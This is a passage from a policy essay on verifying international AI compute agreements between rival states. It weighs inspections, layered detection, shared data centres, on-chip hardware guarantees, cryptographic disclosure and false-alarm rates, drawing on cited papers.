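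Nuclear inspections offer other ways to limit what inspectors see. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), host countries examine inspectors' equipment on arrival, escort them throughout and cover missile parts with soft sheets. The paper also quotes a report in which the International Atomic Energy Agency says there has been no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure of its inspection data since 1970. The agency is judging its own record, but it also says that no inspected government has complained.

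Inspectors would have more trouble finding chips that B never declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements and conclude that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. They report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about ten megawatts but might miss smaller ones. The 5,000 chips needed to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days draw only seven megawatts.

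Public records leave large gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and B could carry out one forbidden run in secret with 800 chips over a year. Intelligence agencies would find more than Epoch did. If governments also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start of the agreement.

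Inspection could worsen relations if A used it to prepare an attack, or even appeared to. If hackers broke into one of B's data centres a month after A's inspectors had visited, B would suspect a connection whether or not there was one, and might expel the inspectors. A would then have to decide whether B was protecting itself or hiding something.

### Six chances to catch the same run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for several independent verification methods, so that a cheat has to defeat them all. It divides the verifier's job into four questions. Did the inspected party's declared work happen as described? Do its models, data and code have the properties the rules require? Has it accounted for everything its known data centres did? Does it have any hidden data centres?

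Their working paper, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, proposes six layers of verification:

- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Suppose there are six independent layers, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation. The chance that at least one detects it is 88 per cent. But if each layer also has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 per cent. The states could agree to act only when at least two layers raise an alarm. That would cut the chance of acting on false alarms to 3 per cent and the chance of detection to 58 per cent. That detection rate is still far above the 32 per cent in Gan's example.

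The layers may be less independent than this. A government that can intimidate a data centre's engineers can probably also silence whistleblowers, coach staff for interviews and get help tampering with the sensors. Baker and colleagues themselves say the effectiveness of the whistleblower layer depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

They think the layers that rely on people are closest to ready. The hardware layers could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, for example in building sensors and in checking whether a finished chip matches its published design. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but nobody has yet built most of these systems and tested them against attack.

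This design could reduce cooperation because some of its layers look like espionage. If a rival government pays Chinese engineers who report violations, Beijing will struggle to distinguish a whistleblower programme from spy recruitment. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting whistleblowers to private reports on a narrow list of subjects. They also warn that verification itself could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, so they would limit it to work that uses thousands of chips for months.

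### A data centre that both sides trust

Cankaya proposes examining B's records inside B's own building. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes examining them in a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. This Oxford proposal is meant to work even if developers can spread a training run across many small sites and algorithms improve quickly.

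B's data centres would produce hashes of their work, as in the example above. B would later send the underlying data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form. Computers there would check that the data matched the hashes and run A's tests on the data, and only the results would leave the centre. A could keep some of its tests secret so that B could not prepare for them.

The hashes could come from the AI chips themselves or from narrow-purpose monitoring devices that the states install in the network. Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think the network devices might take only several months to design, build and deploy. The devices could use older manufacturing methods, so the two states could make them together. Adding new features to the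 AI chips would take years, and nobody can fully verify the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Harack and colleagues say that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to be much harder to verify even then. Their optimism about the network devices needs some caution, because they also say the cost and difficulty of installing them on a large scale are unknown.

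Both governments might fear the shared data centre. It would receive the most valuable secrets of each, so one successful break-in could do more damage than years of ordinary inspections. A host government could also seize it in a crisis. Cankaya's plan avoids these risks by never letting confidential data leave B's building, even if encrypted. But A must then trust equipment that always stays on B's territory, so the plan needs guards, sensors and surprise inspections.

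### Rules built in beside the chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a device that would sit next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. Its processor could monitor the chip and produce reports that other states can check. In a verification-only agreement, the device reports whether the chip has been used within the rules. In what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset-based agreement, it also blocks uses that would break them.

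They compare the two with a simple model. Mutual compliance is worth 1 to each state, and losing a race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. Let *W* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *v* the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. Cheating is then worth

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *v*,

and compliance is better when this is below 1. With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 per cent, compliance is better as long as *v* is below 74 per cent. If *W* rises to 2, that limit falls to 56 per cent.

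Aarne and Petrie also say that compliance is better whatever the value of *v* once the risk of catastrophe, *d*, exceeds 1/*W*, where *W* is the value of winning. Their own formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*. If winning is worth 4, the risk has to exceed 75 per cent, not 25 per cent. The threshold they state therefore makes restraint look much safer than it is when *W* is large.

Under a verification-only agreement, A can start racing as soon as it discovers that B has cheated, which keeps *v* close to one half. If *v* is 55 per cent, cheating is worth only 0.74. But neither state's chips are locked, so both could immediately use all of them for forbidden work, and the resulting race might be very dangerous. Aarne and Petrie note that fear of such a race could discourage cheating.

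A ruleset-based agreement makes it harder to start cheating. But if B finds a flaw that lets it unlock its own chips, A's chips remain restricted by the agreement. If *v* then rises to 85 per cent, cheating is worth 1.15 and B does better by cheating. The worst case is a software flaw that lets B unlock a huge number of chips quickly. If unlocking each chip took hours of skilled work, B's advantage would grow slowly and A would have a better chance of noticing.

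For a first agreement between rivals, a verification-only design seems the better choice. It leaves each state able to respond, and neither has to stake its security on there being no undiscovered flaw. After a minor violation, the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. That might not be enough, since discovering one secret data centre would make people ask how many others there were.

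The model also shows roughly which states would join. Under the main assumptions, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race would get 1.08 from racing, so it would stay out. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent instead of 10, it would get 0.96 from racing, so it would join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could also offer concessions. They acknowledge that treating defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe is unrealistic, and that a more realistic value would make cheating more tempting in some cases.

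Both states would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own processor, with the device locking down if the two disagreed. They think it would be acceptable for this to raise the extra cost from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Or each side could build the protective cases for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. During production, inspectors could test one device in every thousand. If B had tampered in the factory with all 800 chips needed for a hidden run, inspectors would have a 55 per cent chance of testing at least one of them.

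Control over the rules could be the biggest obstacle. If the devices stop working unless the main governments regularly approve a software update, any one of those governments could threaten to shut down its rivals' AI industries by withholding approval. Letting two governments out of three extend the old rules would prevent any one from making this threat alone, but two could still coerce the third. A state that feared such pressure would have good reason to build chips outside the system.

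### What exists and what does not

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, and finds that treaties depend most on the least mature ones. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records and rough power readings, but counting operations reliably on the chip still needs research. NVIDIA's H100 chip has counters that record operations, but engineers designed them for debugging and software can access them, so they would be weak protection against a hostile state.

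Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. Gan's example of a pause lasts less than 19 months, so most of the equipment would have to be in place before it began. Devices outside the chip could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart think companies could design and test one kind of hardware-enabled guarantee in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

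The scores in the next table are judgements, because nobody has tested these designs against a hostile state.

| Design | Warning in time | Protection of secrets | Cost | False alarms | Trust on both sides | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations with inspection | Good at known sites, poor at hidden ones | Poor to fair | Low | Few | Good, since legislators can understand it | Now |
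| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Good if the layers are independent | Fair | Medium to high | Many, unless two layers must agree | Fair, with disputes over spying | Staff-based layers soon, hardware later |
| Monitoring devices and a shared data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Good at known sites | Good until someone breaks in | High | Unknown | Depends on who guards the data centre | A few years |
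| Hardware guarantees, verification only (Aarne and Petrie) | Good for chips that have the device | Good | Medium | Unknown | Depends on a joint design | Two years or more |
| Hardware guarantees, enforced rules (Aarne and Petrie) | Prevents most cheating, but poor after a serious flaw | Good | Medium | A fault could stop lawful work | Poor while one state can block updates | Several years |

Of these designs, only the intelligence and whistleblower layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme find hidden chips by themselves. The most practical starting point is probably to inspect declared sites and register new chips, with each side also using its own intelligence. Network taps could follow once both sides had tested them. Cankaya thinks a system must cost less than 10 per cent of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1 per cent, to be politically acceptable. The early steps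 could probably meet that limit, but no one has published a reliable price for the later ones.

### Separating the answer from everything else

All these designs need a property that Daley calls filterability. A monitoring system is filterable if it can separate the answer about compliance from other information, and if the inspected state can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see does not make a system filterable.

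Nuclear scientists have worked on a version of this problem for warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) sets three goals for an inspection: recognise a real warhead, expose a fake and avoid collecting secrets. One solution is an information barrier, a protected system that takes a sensitive measurement but hides the data from the inspector. But detailed radiation measurements contain so much information that nobody can easily prove they hold no secrets.

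Simpler measurements are easier to accept. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes. No comparable instrument can yet measure whether an AI system will cause harm.

Yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if the verifier can keep asking questions. Suppose A may ask whether a training run was larger than any number it chooses. Ten well-chosen questions would pick out the size of the run from 1,024 possibilities. The agreement should therefore fix the question in advance and limit how often A can ask it. Cankaya's system has a similar leak, because A could make its computer disagree with B's and use the failed check as a signal. He proposes letting B demand an investigation if such faults exceed a set limit.

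Daley's tests for leakage would cover repeated queries, as well as answers combined with other data. He cites recent work that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks, but warns that this does not show that filtering would work for a whole inspection system against a hostile state. Safeguards in a data centre also could not control what A infers from its satellites.

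In principle, cryptography could solve part of the problem. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that designs a drug and proves a claim about the molecule to a possible business partner without disclosing its structure. Ideally, checking the proof would also take much less work than the original calculation. But the paper cites results showing that this is not always possible when the calculation relies on an outside source of answers, even without the privacy requirement. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement for his isolated computers if the technology matures.

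### Secrets shared only with a partner that cooperates

A state might reveal more if it could disclose information on the condition that the other side behaves well. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies this possibility for advanced computer programs that can read one another's code, or people with equally good technology for making binding promises.

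In the main example, two countries, A and B, are close to war over territory. A must propose how to divide it without knowing whether B's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point in B's defences, which A could then attack.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by going to war. A strong B would win 80 per cent of the time and a weak B 30 per cent, so a strong B expects 70 from war and a weak B expects 20. If A thinks B is probably weak, it offers 20, and a strong B goes to war. A strong B could get an offer of 70 by letting inspectors confirm its strength. But if A then attacked the weak point, B would lose 30 and be left with 40, so it keeps the inspectors out and the two countries fight. Both would do better with a settlement that gave B 75 and A 25, because a strong B expects 70 from war and A expects only 10.

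DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side use a commitment device that determines what the side reveals and how it acts, based on the other side's device. B's device discloses B's secrets only if A's device binds A to offer 75 to a strong B and to leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, B reveals nothing and fights. This gives A a reason to accept the restriction, so the two sides avoid the war.

They prove a more general result, of the kind game theorists call a folk theorem. With these devices, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as that player could expect if the others set out to punish that player. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes the players would choose, so they could still fail to agree on one.

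The assumptions are demanding:

- The players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is.
- Nobody can disclose a false type.
- Each device can examine the others and cannot break its commitments.
- Players can withhold their secrets from anyone they are punishing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say such abilities are beyond current systems. Governments are even further from having them, because no device can stop an army from using what its inspectors have learned. For an AI agreement, it is more realistic to prevent A from learning the secret. Cankaya's isolated computers partly achieve this, since they process B's records but release only an agreed verdict.

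Conditional disclosure can also fail when both sides want to cooperate. The simplest programs cooperate only with an exact match, so a harmless difference between them would make both refuse. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct programs that can cooperate with a wider range of partners. Governments would face the same problem if each promised to open its data centres only after the other met conditions that the two understood differently.

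### Trials, alarms and gradual access

Governments could test the equipment together before they agreed to any limit on AI, as the seismic experts did before the test-ban treaty. That preparation took two decades, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or with each country working separately. The testers would agree beforehand on how a cheat might behave, disclose who had paid for the work and let others repeat it. They would publish the uncertainty in their results but keep the most useful evasion methods secret.

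Joint trials might also help with ratification, because senators who cannot judge a network tap themselves may listen to an American weapons scientist who has spent a year trying to fool one.

The trials themselves could leak secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that people who develop verification methods together could learn about a rival's hardware and its vulnerabilities. The two countries could reduce this risk by starting with old chips in a building not used for sensitive work. The same paper notes that cooperation could make the methods compatible with each country's existing equipment.

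One purpose of the trials would be to measure how often honest work looks like cheating. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises a false alarm. He reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but when nobody was trying to deceive it. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 jobs are forbidden training runs, and the software misjudges 5 per cent of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would flag about 509 jobs, and only 2 per cent of those would be forbidden.

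An alarm of this kind should lead to another check, not a diplomatic crisis. Rerunning a job is a better test, but it can also produce mistakes because two chips may round numbers differently or a component may fail. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it checked one million a day and averaged one random error per million, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one false mismatch on any given day.

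The states should therefore agree in advance on what happens after a mismatch. They might first rerun the work on different machines, then examine more records, and then send inspectors. Cankaya says such a procedure must reliably end with a finding of either technical error or malice, though he leaves its design open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection of any site in another member's territory to investigate a suspected violation. Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, so neither would have to wait for the other to agree that something was wrong.

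Access could also widen in steps, with each state opening more only after the other has done the same. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a method that would suit this. Each country gives the other a hashed declaration of its entire stockpile, then reveals parts of it over time. Neither can rewrite the hidden parts, because they would no longer match the hashes. The method combines American and Russian families of hash functions so that neither side has to rely on the other's.

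Suppose B declares 100 data centres in this way and understates the number of chips at five of them. A picks ten at random, B reveals those entries and inspectors visit the sites. They have a 42 per cent chance of finding a false entry. After another ten visits the chance rises to 68 per cent, with only a fifth of B's sites opened. The method cannot reveal a data centre that B left out of the declaration, so A would still need its own intelligence and a register of chip sales.

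Small steps limit what each side loses if the other stops cooperating, but they take time. If each country opened ten sites every three months, it would need more than two years to open all 100, which is longer than the pause in Gan's example can last. It would be better to take most of these steps before a pause begins, when a state that discovers a false entry has not yet given up any of its own development.
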